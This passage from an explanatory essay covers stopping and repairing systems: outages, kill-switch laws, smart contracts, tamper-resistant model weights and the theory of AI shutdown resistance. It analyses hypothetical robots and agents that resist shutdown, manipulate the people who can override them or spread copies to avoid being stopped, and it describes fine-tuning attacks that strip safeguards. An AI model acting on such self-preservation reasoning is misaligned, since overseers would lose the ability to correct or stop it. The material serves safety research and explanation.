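The 80% figure is a rate among reported harms. In many of these incidents nobody ordered a stop, so the figure is not the rate at which a stop function fails to obey an order. An event is also less likely to enter the database if someone stops the system before it hurts anyone, so the true share of stops is probably higher. And because the database covers only harms from AI, it cannot show how often people stop a system that was doing no harm. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the study that stops should simply be easier to trigger.

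Perez classed only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting interruption. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. As he describes them, neither case shows that the system was trying to avoid a stop.

### Laws that order a stop

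Perez also examined 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding duty or power to stop. Only three are aimed at a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. His count depends on which instruments he chose, and he left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as driving. California's vehicle regulator, for example, has suspended permits for driverless cars without a special AI law.

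Most of the instruments also treat an AI system as if it could be stopped at one point. For a language-model agent, which is a language model given tools and a task and left to take many steps by itself, Perez counts at least six such points. Someone can stop the model producing output, cut off the agent's tools, shut down the server that runs the agent's program, shut down the servers that run the model, withhold the processors, or cut the power. Different companies usually control these, and each stop is partial. The program can still carry out instructions it received before the model stopped, and an agent that loses one tool may use another. Even a power cut doesn't undo sent messages or completed payments, and it may destroy the logs that investigators need.

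The United States has no law specifically for stopping a running AI system, so in June 2026 its government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow and already known. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American users, whom the order did not cover. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

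The pending *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the House on 23 July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require finer controls. Large developers would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these after a serious incident. According to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), such incidents include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

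Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and that defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A developer under such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators and make a mistaken stop easier to reverse.

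The House referred the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity, and it has not become law. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. By Perez's reading, none of its four measures acts on the servers, processors or power supply, and the bill does not say in what order developers should apply the measures. Stopping an agent partway through a money transfer would require a set order of steps as much as shutting down a reactor does.

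## Modification: locks that keep out attackers and repairers alike

To repair a faulty system, an operator must be able to modify it, not just stop it. Many systems restrict modification because anyone who can change a system's code can make it do almost anything. An intruder could alter a program to copy passwords, or send customers a malicious update that looks like the maker's. The usual defence is to accept only changes that carry the maker's digital signature, the same proof of origin that a stop order can carry.

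A signature identifies who issued a change but does not show that the change is sound. A signature check also blocks repairs by an owner who knows how to fix a fault but does not hold the key.

### Genuine software that is too old

An attacker can get past a signature check by installing an older version of the maker's own software. Suppose version 7 of a payment terminal's program has a flaw that lets thieves read card numbers, and version 8 fixes it. Version 7 still has a valid signature, so a thief can put it back on the terminal and use the flaw. In August 2024 the security researcher Alon Leviev showed how to make Windows' own update process replace current system files with old, vulnerable ones while the computer kept reporting that it was up to date.

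Rollback protection blocks this attack with a counter that nobody can lower. The counter stores the lowest version number the terminal will accept, in some designs by burning tiny fuses on the chip. Once version 8 has raised the counter to 8, the terminal rejects version 7, no matter who tries to install it.

This becomes a problem if version 8 is faulty. If it declines every card from one bank, the shopkeeper's quickest remedy would be to go back to version 7, as the accounting system in IBM's example did after its bad upgrade. But the terminal rejects the older version whether the shopkeeper or a thief tries to install it. The maker has to write, test and sign a version 9, and the bank's customers have to pay in cash until it arrives. If the maker has gone out of business, nobody can sign a new version.

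Designers can reduce the conflict by choosing when the counter goes up. Many Android phones keep the old system in a second storage area and raise the counter only after the new system has started successfully, so the phone can still run the old one if the update fails to start. This does not help with a fault that appears a week later. Designers can also keep a separate security number that rises only when a release closes a serious security hole. Operators can then move freely between versions with the same security number and are blocked only from versions that are dangerous to run.

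### Facebook's outage, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook was doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A command meant to measure spare capacity cut every connection in the backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug in it let this one through, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, which draws on an account by Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice president of infrastructure.

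A protective feature then made matters worse. Facebook's name servers translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses and announce routes that show the rest of the internet how to reach them. A name server that cannot reach the data centres withdraws its routes, because the most likely cause is a bad connection at its own site, and traffic moves to healthy sites. On 4 October all the name servers lost contact with the data centres at the same time, so they all withdrew their routes. They were still running, but nobody could reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the outage as looking from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from the data centres all at once.

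A rule letting a site withdraw only while others were still reachable would have prevented this second failure. It would not have restored Facebook, because the data centres were still cut off from one another. But it might have made the repair easier, since losing the name servers also broke many of the internal tools engineers used to investigate outages.

The engineers could not fix the backbone remotely because both their normal network access and the separate "out-of-band" network they kept for emergencies were down. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them. According to Janardhan, it took extra time to activate the secure procedures that let the engineers in and allowed them to work on the equipment.

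Once the backbone was working, Facebook restored its services gradually because a sudden surge of traffic could have caused new crashes, Engadget reported. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, put the outage at almost six hours, though it had earlier reported more than seven. The failure took down Facebook, Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram and disrupted the lives of tens of millions of people. It probably cost the company about $60 million, according to an estimate quoted in Communications of the ACM.

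Facebook had rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, but never the backbone, and it said it would look for ways to simulate that too. Janardhan still thought the hardening was worth it, since it improved security every day and slowed recovery only in a rare event. That is a fair defence of the locked buildings, but it does not explain why the emergency network failed along with the main one, which is why people had to travel to the buildings. Fred Cohen, a security researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, blamed the design more broadly. He thought no single act should have had such consequences and that, since all tools have bugs, Facebook should not have relied on one audit tool.

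A repair path can also depend on the system it is meant to repair. @Scale, the site of Meta's engineering conferences, describes a bug in a scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs across a data centre. The scheduler wrongly stopped a service it depended on, and so stopped working itself. Engineers therefore lost the tool they would normally have used to reverse the change that introduced the bug. Because they had released the change in stages, it affected only one data centre, and they could send users' traffic elsewhere while they looked for another way to fix the scheduler.

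### CrowdStrike's outage, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor looks for signs of an attack on a customer's computer. It includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the driver loads early in startup so that it can stop malware that launches before ordinary programs do. The company also sends the sensor frequent small files describing new attack patterns, which take effect without changing the sensor's code.

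One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for a value there. One of the patterns sent on 19 July did specify a value, and the sensor tried to read a 21st entry that did not exist. Because the error happened in the kernel, it crashed the whole computer.

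CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The withdrawal did little for computers that had already crashed. They restarted, loaded the driver and crashed again, often before they could connect to the network and download the corrected file. Some downloaded it after repeated restarts. On many others, someone had to start the computer in Windows safe mode, which does not load such drivers, and delete the faulty file by hand. Safe mode served roughly the same purpose as the Mars rover Spirit's "crippled mode", but JPL could order Spirit into that mode by radio.

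Encryption slowed the work. Many companies encrypt their computers' disks so that a thief cannot read them, and on those machines the technician first had to type a 48-digit recovery key. A company that stored its keys only on servers that had also crashed had to repair the servers first. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing 8.5 million computers by hand would take over two million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

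CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check that an entry exists before reading it. It also now sends each new pattern to a small group of computers first, and to larger groups only if no problems appear. Customers can now choose where and when to install updates. CrowdStrike had sent patterns out quickly to protect against new attacks, and these measures delay that protection. But a delay of a few hours seems better than exposing every customer to the same mistake within minutes.

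Stronger protection against tampering would not have prevented the crashes, because the file was genuine. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concluded that an attacker could not have used the bug to take over a computer. The damage came from an authorised change to a component that had to work before any further change could arrive. Microsoft has since changed Windows so that a computer that repeatedly fails to start can enter a separate recovery system, connect to the internet from there and download a fix, without loading the driver that keeps crashing it.

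### Contracts that nobody can change

Some developers deliberately make a program unchangeable so that its users need not trust anyone. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment when goods arrive. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, thousands of computers each keep a copy of the same ledger, which includes the contract's code. Each block of entries contains a number computed from the block before it, so altering an old entry would invalidate every later block. Under the network's rules, no ordinary transaction can rewrite a contract's code, and the other computers would reject a block containing such a change.

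The author of such a contract has no more power over it than anyone else. This reassures users who fear the author will change the terms and take their money, but it also makes any bug permanent. In November 2017 a user, apparently by accident, took control of shared code that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on and destroyed it. The wallets held more than 500,000 ether. The address of the shared code was permanently written into them, so their owners could not switch to a replacement, and the money is still stuck.

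The only remedy in such a case is to persuade the people who run the network to change its rules. In 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO, the people running Ethereum changed its rules to move the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Some of those running the network rejected the change and continued the old ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. After the wallet accident, a proposal for a similar rescue failed.

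Authors who want to keep some control over a smart contract have to build it in before they deploy the contract. The simplest form is a pause key. The contract stores a value that is either "running" or "paused", and its functions check this value before they do anything. Only a person with the right key can change the value. Pausing stops the losses from a bug but does not fix the bug, and users' money stays in the contract unless the author has planned a way to withdraw it.

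An upgrade key restores the author's power to change a contract's rules. Users send their requests to a small contract called a proxy, which holds the money and the address of a second contract containing the rules. When the author finds a bug, she deploys a corrected version of the second contract and uses the key to replace the old address in the proxy with the new one. No existing code has changed, but the proxy now follows the corrected rules.

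The users then have to trust whoever holds the key, since an upgrade can also install rules that send all the money to the key holder. A thief who steals the key has the same power. Many projects therefore require several people to sign an upgrade, or make each upgrade wait for perhaps two days so that users who dislike it can withdraw. When an upgrade fixes a bug, the wait also gives attackers time to exploit it, because the pending fix is public. A separate key that lets one person pause the system at once reduces this risk.

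### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025, requires this kind of control in smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act for smart contract* explains that the requirement does not cover smart contracts that a business uses only for its own internal processes.

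Under the article reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, a contract must be robust enough to avoid functional errors and "withstand manipulation by third parties". It must also allow "safe termination and interruption", so it needs internal functions that can reset or stop it. If someone ends the contract, it must be possible to archive its data, logic and code so that others can later check what it did. Access controls must protect it throughout, and it must match the terms of the agreement.

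These requirements are more compatible than critics have suggested. A pause key works on a public blockchain because the ledger preserves the contract's code but lets the value "paused" change. Stellar, a foundation that supports a public blockchain, warned before the law was final that requiring stop functions could be unworkable on such networks. That objection is stronger for contracts already in use without a stop function, since nobody can add one, and for contracts whose whole purpose is that nobody should be able to interfere with them.

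The article does not settle who may stop the contract. Its preamble adds that interruption "implies mutual consent by the parties". Requiring consent prevents one party from stopping a contract merely because it has become inconvenient. But if a bug sends one company far more data than it should receive, that company has a reason to withhold consent. The article also requires only a way to stop the contract, so a contract that can be stopped but not repaired would comply.

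Article 36 is still law, but it may be deleted. The European Commission proposed the deletion in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill separate from the similarly named amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from June 2026, kept the deletion, citing unclear terms, compliance costs and a stop requirement "potentially incompatible" with blockchains built on unchangeable ledgers. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their overall position in October, but that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too. In early December, a split in the Parliament's largest group had put its work on the bill on hold, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

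### AI agents that hold their own keys

Some developers now combine these techniques with language models to create agents that even they cannot stop or change. They run the agent's program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The program creates the secret key to its own cryptocurrency wallet there, so no person ever has the key. The processor also issues a signed statement identifying the code it is running, which outsiders can use to check that nobody secretly controls the agent.

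Botao Amber Hu, Yuhan Liu and Helena Rong interviewed founders, developers and other experts about such agents for a 2025 study, *Trustless Autonomy*. A central attraction was that users would not have to trust a company that could change the agent or take its money. The drawback, according to the study, is that the seal guarantees only that the program runs as written. The language model that makes the decisions still invents facts and makes mistakes, and the people who notice may have no way to intervene.

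How hard such an agent is to control depends on what it needs from others. If it relies on a commercial language model, the company that runs the model can cut it off. If it runs on a single rented machine, the owner cannot read its key but can still unplug the machine. It would be much harder to stop if it used a model with downloadable weights, paid for machines in several countries and kept copies of its key in sealed processors on each of them. Its operators would then have the same difficulty as someone trying to stop the Xerox worm one segment at a time.

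Repairing the agent may be harder than stopping it. If the sealed environment releases the wallet key only to the exact program that created the key, a corrected version of the program cannot get it. The developers can avoid this by including an upgrade rule from the start, but then users have to trust whoever can invoke the rule, and the design was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Model weights that resist retraining

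Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have the opposite worry. They cannot take a model back once it is public, and anyone can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new examples. A few hundred examples can be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive further training.

One method is to rehearse the attack during training. In the version that Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, the developer first removes or scrambles the dangerous knowledge. The training program then repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much of the dangerous ability returns. It uses the result to adjust the original so that the same attack would recover less next time. In outline, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

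L_keep(θ) + λ × L_attack(A(θ)).

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_attack is large if the attack restores the dangerous ability, L_keep is large if the model gets worse at ordinary work, and λ sets the balance between the two.

This protects the model only as far as the rehearsed attacks resemble real ones. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguard held through thousands of training steps. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then showed, in work presented in 2025, that modest changes to the attacker's training settings could defeat it. Such results led to *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It searched for the most effective settings for each attack on each model, as a determined attacker would. The most damaging attack was usually fine-tuning the model on harmful requests worded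 to get round its safeguards. Some defences did better than others, but the tests give little reason to rely on any against a patient attacker.

Safeguards have lasted longer when developers kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Filtering also suits knowledge better than behaviour, since a developer cannot make a model honest simply by leaving documents out.

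Most developers have not published evidence on how well their models resist tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

If these safeguards improve, they may create the same problem as the payment terminal's counter. Suppose a hospital downloads a model that refuses to answer questions about drug overdoses because its developer defined dangerous chemistry too broadly. The hospital then fine-tunes the model on correct answers. Training works the same way on a doctor's examples as on a poisoner's, so weights that resist one will tend to resist the other. This resistance is a property of the weights and needs no goal on the model's part, unlike the behaviour of models that act differently when they have information that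 someone is retraining them.

The objection matters less if the safeguard is narrow. A model hardened only against relearning how to make a virus more contagious may still learn a hospital's record system or stop giving wrong doses. But if developers harden a model's general behaviour or values, they also protect any mistakes they made in them. Filtering has an advantage here because it mostly increases the resources needed for learning, so a hospital with good data and enough computing power could still teach the model what it lacks, though so could a well-funded attacker.

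### Repairing from an unlocked copy

The developer can answer this objection by keeping a private copy of the model from before the hardening. It can then correct that copy, harden it again and release the result. The public version can then resist everyone's changes, including the developer's, without making the mistake permanent. Software makers do much the same when they keep their source code and publish only signed programs.

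The reply works best when the developer also runs the model, because the developer can then replace the faulty version everywhere at once. If the weights are downloadable, the hospital has to wait for the developer to acknowledge the fault and pay for the repair. If the developer has closed or moved on to newer models, a corrected version may never come. Even if one does, people who prefer the old version can keep using it, and a hospital that has adapted the model to its own work will have to adapt the new version too.

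When developers build in a safeguard by filtering the training data, they have no earlier unlocked copy of the model to return to. If the filter removed too much, they can try to teach the model the missing material, which the filtering has made harder, or retrain it from the start, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Even when an unlocked copy exists, it doesn't help if it already contains the mistake and nobody can work out how to correct it.

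Keeping the copy is risky because anyone who steals it has the model without its protection. Developers can limit the risk by storing the copy offline and requiring several people to approve its use. Those precautions would also slow an urgent repair, much as the locked data centres slowed Facebook's engineers.

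## From mechanism to motive: why a goal can produce self-protection nobody built

Model weights can resist retraining without any goal, but a system with a goal can resist correction in a different way. Here, having a goal means only that the system chooses actions by predicting which of them will bring about a certain result, which does not require feelings. If the system predicts that a correction will prevent that result, it has a reason to prevent the correction, even though no engineer gave it a lock or a restart rule.

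### Four robots that stay on

Suppose an operator tries to switch off four warehouse robots and fails each time.

One robot has a restart script, like the manager program that restarted the payment service. The script starts the robot's software whenever it stops, even if the robot has no work to do. Deleting the script removes the robot's resistance to being stopped.

Another robot learned its behaviour by trial and error. During training, staff often stopped it in the loading bay, so it earned less reward there. It now avoids the bay, the only place where anyone can reach its off switch, though it may have no information about switches. To remove the resistance, engineers have to retrain it with a method that keeps interruptions from affecting what it learns.

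A third robot makes plans. Its task is to move 500 crates by morning. It predicts that it will move none while it is off, so it parks with its switch against a wall whenever the operator comes near. It would stop doing this if the crates were already in place, if it expected another robot to finish the job, or if its goal gave more weight to the operator's orders than to the crates.

Staying on is itself one of the last robot's goals, so it would still have a reason to resist shutdown if something else could move the crates. Someone has to delete that goal or rank it below the operator's orders. The robot may resist this too, because either change would make it less likely to keep itself on.

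The operator cannot tell from one failed shutdown which kind of robot she is dealing with, but she can learn more by changing the circumstances. If a robot lets her reach the switch as soon as another robot takes over its crates, it was probably protecting the task rather than itself.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards and adjusting its behaviour so that it collects more of them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Its owner wants it to learn to go outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot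 could learn to disable its stop button for the same reason.

Part of their remedy is to have the interruption change the robot's choices rather than its surroundings. When it rains, a signal makes the robot drive itself indoors, so its training data look as if it had decided to go in. The training method must then keep these forced moves from lowering the value the robot assigns to going outside.

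Two standard methods differ on exactly this point. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, r, and the value of the next situation, s′:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next

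The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the robot has just gone outside and the rain signal turns it back. Q-learning estimates the value of going outside from the best action available there, which is carrying a box, even though the robot didn't get to carry one. Sarsa uses the retreat that actually followed. After many wet days, Sarsa's estimate for going outside has fallen, while Q-learning's has not.

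Orseau and Armstrong prove that a robot trained by Q-learning ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, a property they call safe interruptibility. Sarsa lacks this property but gains it with a small change, which is to compute the learning target using an action drawn from the robot's current policy instead of the action the interruption forced.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that keeps trying every action. If the rain signal turned the robot back every time, the robot would never learn how much reward it gets for carrying boxes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop signal fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero during training. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a physical robot with such a button would break the ISO standard for emergency stops, which requires them to always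 work.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also extends its result to an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer, that learns to act well in a very wide class of environments. High intelligence therefore does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. The paper leaves open whether the result holds for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models with these methods. The paper also leaves open how to handle interruptions the agent should prepare for, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it may be halfway up a ramp with a heavy box when the power goes off.

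### Omohundro's argument, premise by premise

Safe interruptibility works by keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns about its task. An agent that learns about off switches elsewhere, such as from text, could still plan around them. In a March 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would do so. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play chess once someone turns it off, so it will act to prevent that.

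Suppose the robot wins six games a day, and its operator plans to switch it off tonight instead of in 30 days. It would then win 180 fewer games. An attempt to block the switch with a 5% chance of success would therefore gain nine wins on average, so the robot should make the attempt even if it takes all of today and loses the robot six wins.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) thought the argument simple enough for a nine-year-old to understand, but recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to object. The argument depends on four premises, and people have raised serious objections to each.

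**The agent has a goal that depends on its future operation.** Some goals do not. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goal, where the less capable one may best serve that goal by destroying itself and leaving everything to the other. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that if an agent's desires were random, we should not think it more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports this finding and replies that this is not a matter of chance when a goal takes time to achieve. An agent with a week's work to do achieves less if it stops on day three. Clark's reply seems right for most agents people build, since people don't assign them tasks at random.

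In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to count the goals that favour staying on. They considered a trained agent in a situation it had never met, where it could shut down or move to other states that it could keep returning to. If a set of rewards makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of those other states means shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. With ten such states, every set of rewards that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that do not. If training is equally likely to produce any of these sets, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one in 11.

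Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all possible goals are equally likely. An AI system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake it has never encountered, because it has learned about theft in general. It may have learned about shutdown requests in general in the same way. The counting argument shows that many possible goals would lead a system to resist shutdown, but not how often training produces those goals.

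**The agent has information about its off switch.** *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves and positions it searches. More computing power would let the program search further ahead, but would never lead it to consider being unplugged. This is correct for ordinary chess programs. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) likewise accepts that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, shuts down whenever people want it to because it has no information about shutdown and no way to prevent it. The objection does not apply to an agent that reads its company's email, because it may find a message saying when someone will switch it off.

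**The agent has some means of preventing shutdown.** Engineers can put the switch out of its reach. In his talk, Omohundro said that an intelligent system treats barriers as problems to solve, though he was discussing barriers to changing its own code. This assumes that the barrier has a weakness the system can find. Software cannot get past a cut power cable, however clever it is. Clark adds that an agent with no worthwhile way to weaken human control has only "a regret", not an incentive. But an agent that talks to its operators can usually try to persuade them to leave it on.

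If the agent does have broad means, the self-protective features described in earlier sections can reappear without anyone designing them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects such agents to harden their hardware, store their data redundantly, defend themselves against intruders and spread copies of themselves in different places. He also expects them to resist modification. A robot that wants only to play chess would resist having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. Engineers could delete the copies one by one, as users at Xerox stopped segments of the worm, but the agent would still have a reason to make more.

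**The agent has no stronger reason to allow shutdown.** Omohundro describes self-protection as a tendency that operates unless something explicitly contradicts it. His chess robot would attack the person trying to unplug it because its only goal is to play chess. Thorstad objects that real agents may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on might serve one of those goals and still be the wrong choice overall, so anyone making the argument needs to specify what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them.

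Clark argues that even an agent whose goal is human welfare might manipulate the few people who can override it, though it would have no reason to kill anyone. Suppose six people hold that power over a system that serves eight billion. If the agent simply adds up everyone's welfare, any harm to those six counts for very little beside the gain it predicts for everyone else. The argument applies only if the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that an override would correct one of its mistakes. Researchers have also studied agents that are less certain.

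### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to do what a certain person values, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off. This robot treats a stop as evidence that the action was bad, whereas safe interruptibility prevents the agent from learning anything from a stop.

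Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to its operator and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to the operator and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. That is 8 better than acting at once and 6 better than switching off.

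Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person. It expects to do strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is. The result also requires that the robot's goal be value for the person rather than for itself, and that her decisions depend on that value. If the robot thought the switch went off at random, deferring would teach it nothing about the action's value.

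If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. But if she wrongly stops one good action in ten and allows one bad action in ten, deferring is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 20, or about 8.9, so the robot does better by acting without her.

| The robot's belief | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 10% of the time |
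|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −20 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The less certain robot would defer to her even if she erred 40% of the time, but the confident one would stop deferring once her error rate passed about 2%.

The robot might also disobey an order that it had heard and understood. Out of 1,000 such proposals, it expects 990 to be good and ten to be bad. The operator stops 99 of the good ones and nine of the bad ones. By the robot's estimate, 99 of her 108 stop orders are mistakes, and ignoring an order is worth 7.5 on average.

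Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, distinguishes learning a user's answer from deferring to it. An assistant that is fairly sure its user would like an expensive hotel still has reason to hear her answer, but deferring means following that answer whatever it is. In Neth's example, the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. It stops asking permission once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. Answers can mislead because of a poor connection, or because people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Some agents, such as those that give special weight to the worst case, might prefer not to hear the answer at all because it could mislead them.

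For a belief that follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the advantage of deferring over the next best choice:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the action's average value and σ² is its variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement both give the robot more reason to defer. A strong opinion about the action gives it less reason to defer, and this effect grows the more often she overrules the robot.

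A system is sometimes right to refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) mentions stock trading in milliseconds, where a person cannot process the data in time. Designers of aircraft protections likewise had to weigh the pilot's errors against the system's.

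A designer cannot solve the problem just by making the robot very unsure. A robot with too little confidence can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. The robot needs as much uncertainty as its evidence justifies. An overconfident robot has the least reason to defer when it is most badly wrong. The model also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

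### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game is about an agent that wants to serve someone. Thornley, a philosopher, asks what happens with agents in general. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the basic setting the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These choices change only the probability that someone presses it. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will try to cause it. The proof needs six conditions:

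- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences do not run in a circle.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between prospects that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

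The theorem would be harmless if agents had no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents often have one, because they distinguish between better and worse results. Suppose a factory agent ranks shutdown equal to making five parts. It prefers six parts to five, so it must also prefer six parts to shutdown, and it will protect itself from the button when it expects to make six. It must also prefer shutdown to making four parts, so it will try to get the button pressed when it expects to make only four. This reasoning requires an agent that can rank any two outcomes. An agent with gaps in its preferences could prefer six parts to five without ranking either against shutdown, and Thornley has since proposed a remedy based on such gaps.

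The third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence the shutdown button later, and that a more patient agent will give up more. For example, suppose an agent expects to produce 100 units next week unless someone shuts it down, and it can cut the chance of shutdown from 30% to 10%. Doing so raises its expected output next week by 20 units. If the agent values next week's output at 90% of today's, it will give up as many as 18 units today to interfere with the button. If it values next week's output at only 10% of today's, it will give up at most two, but an agent that cares so little about next week is not much use for long projects.

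Any agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley looks for a solution by considering which of them an agent could break.

### Thorstad's reply

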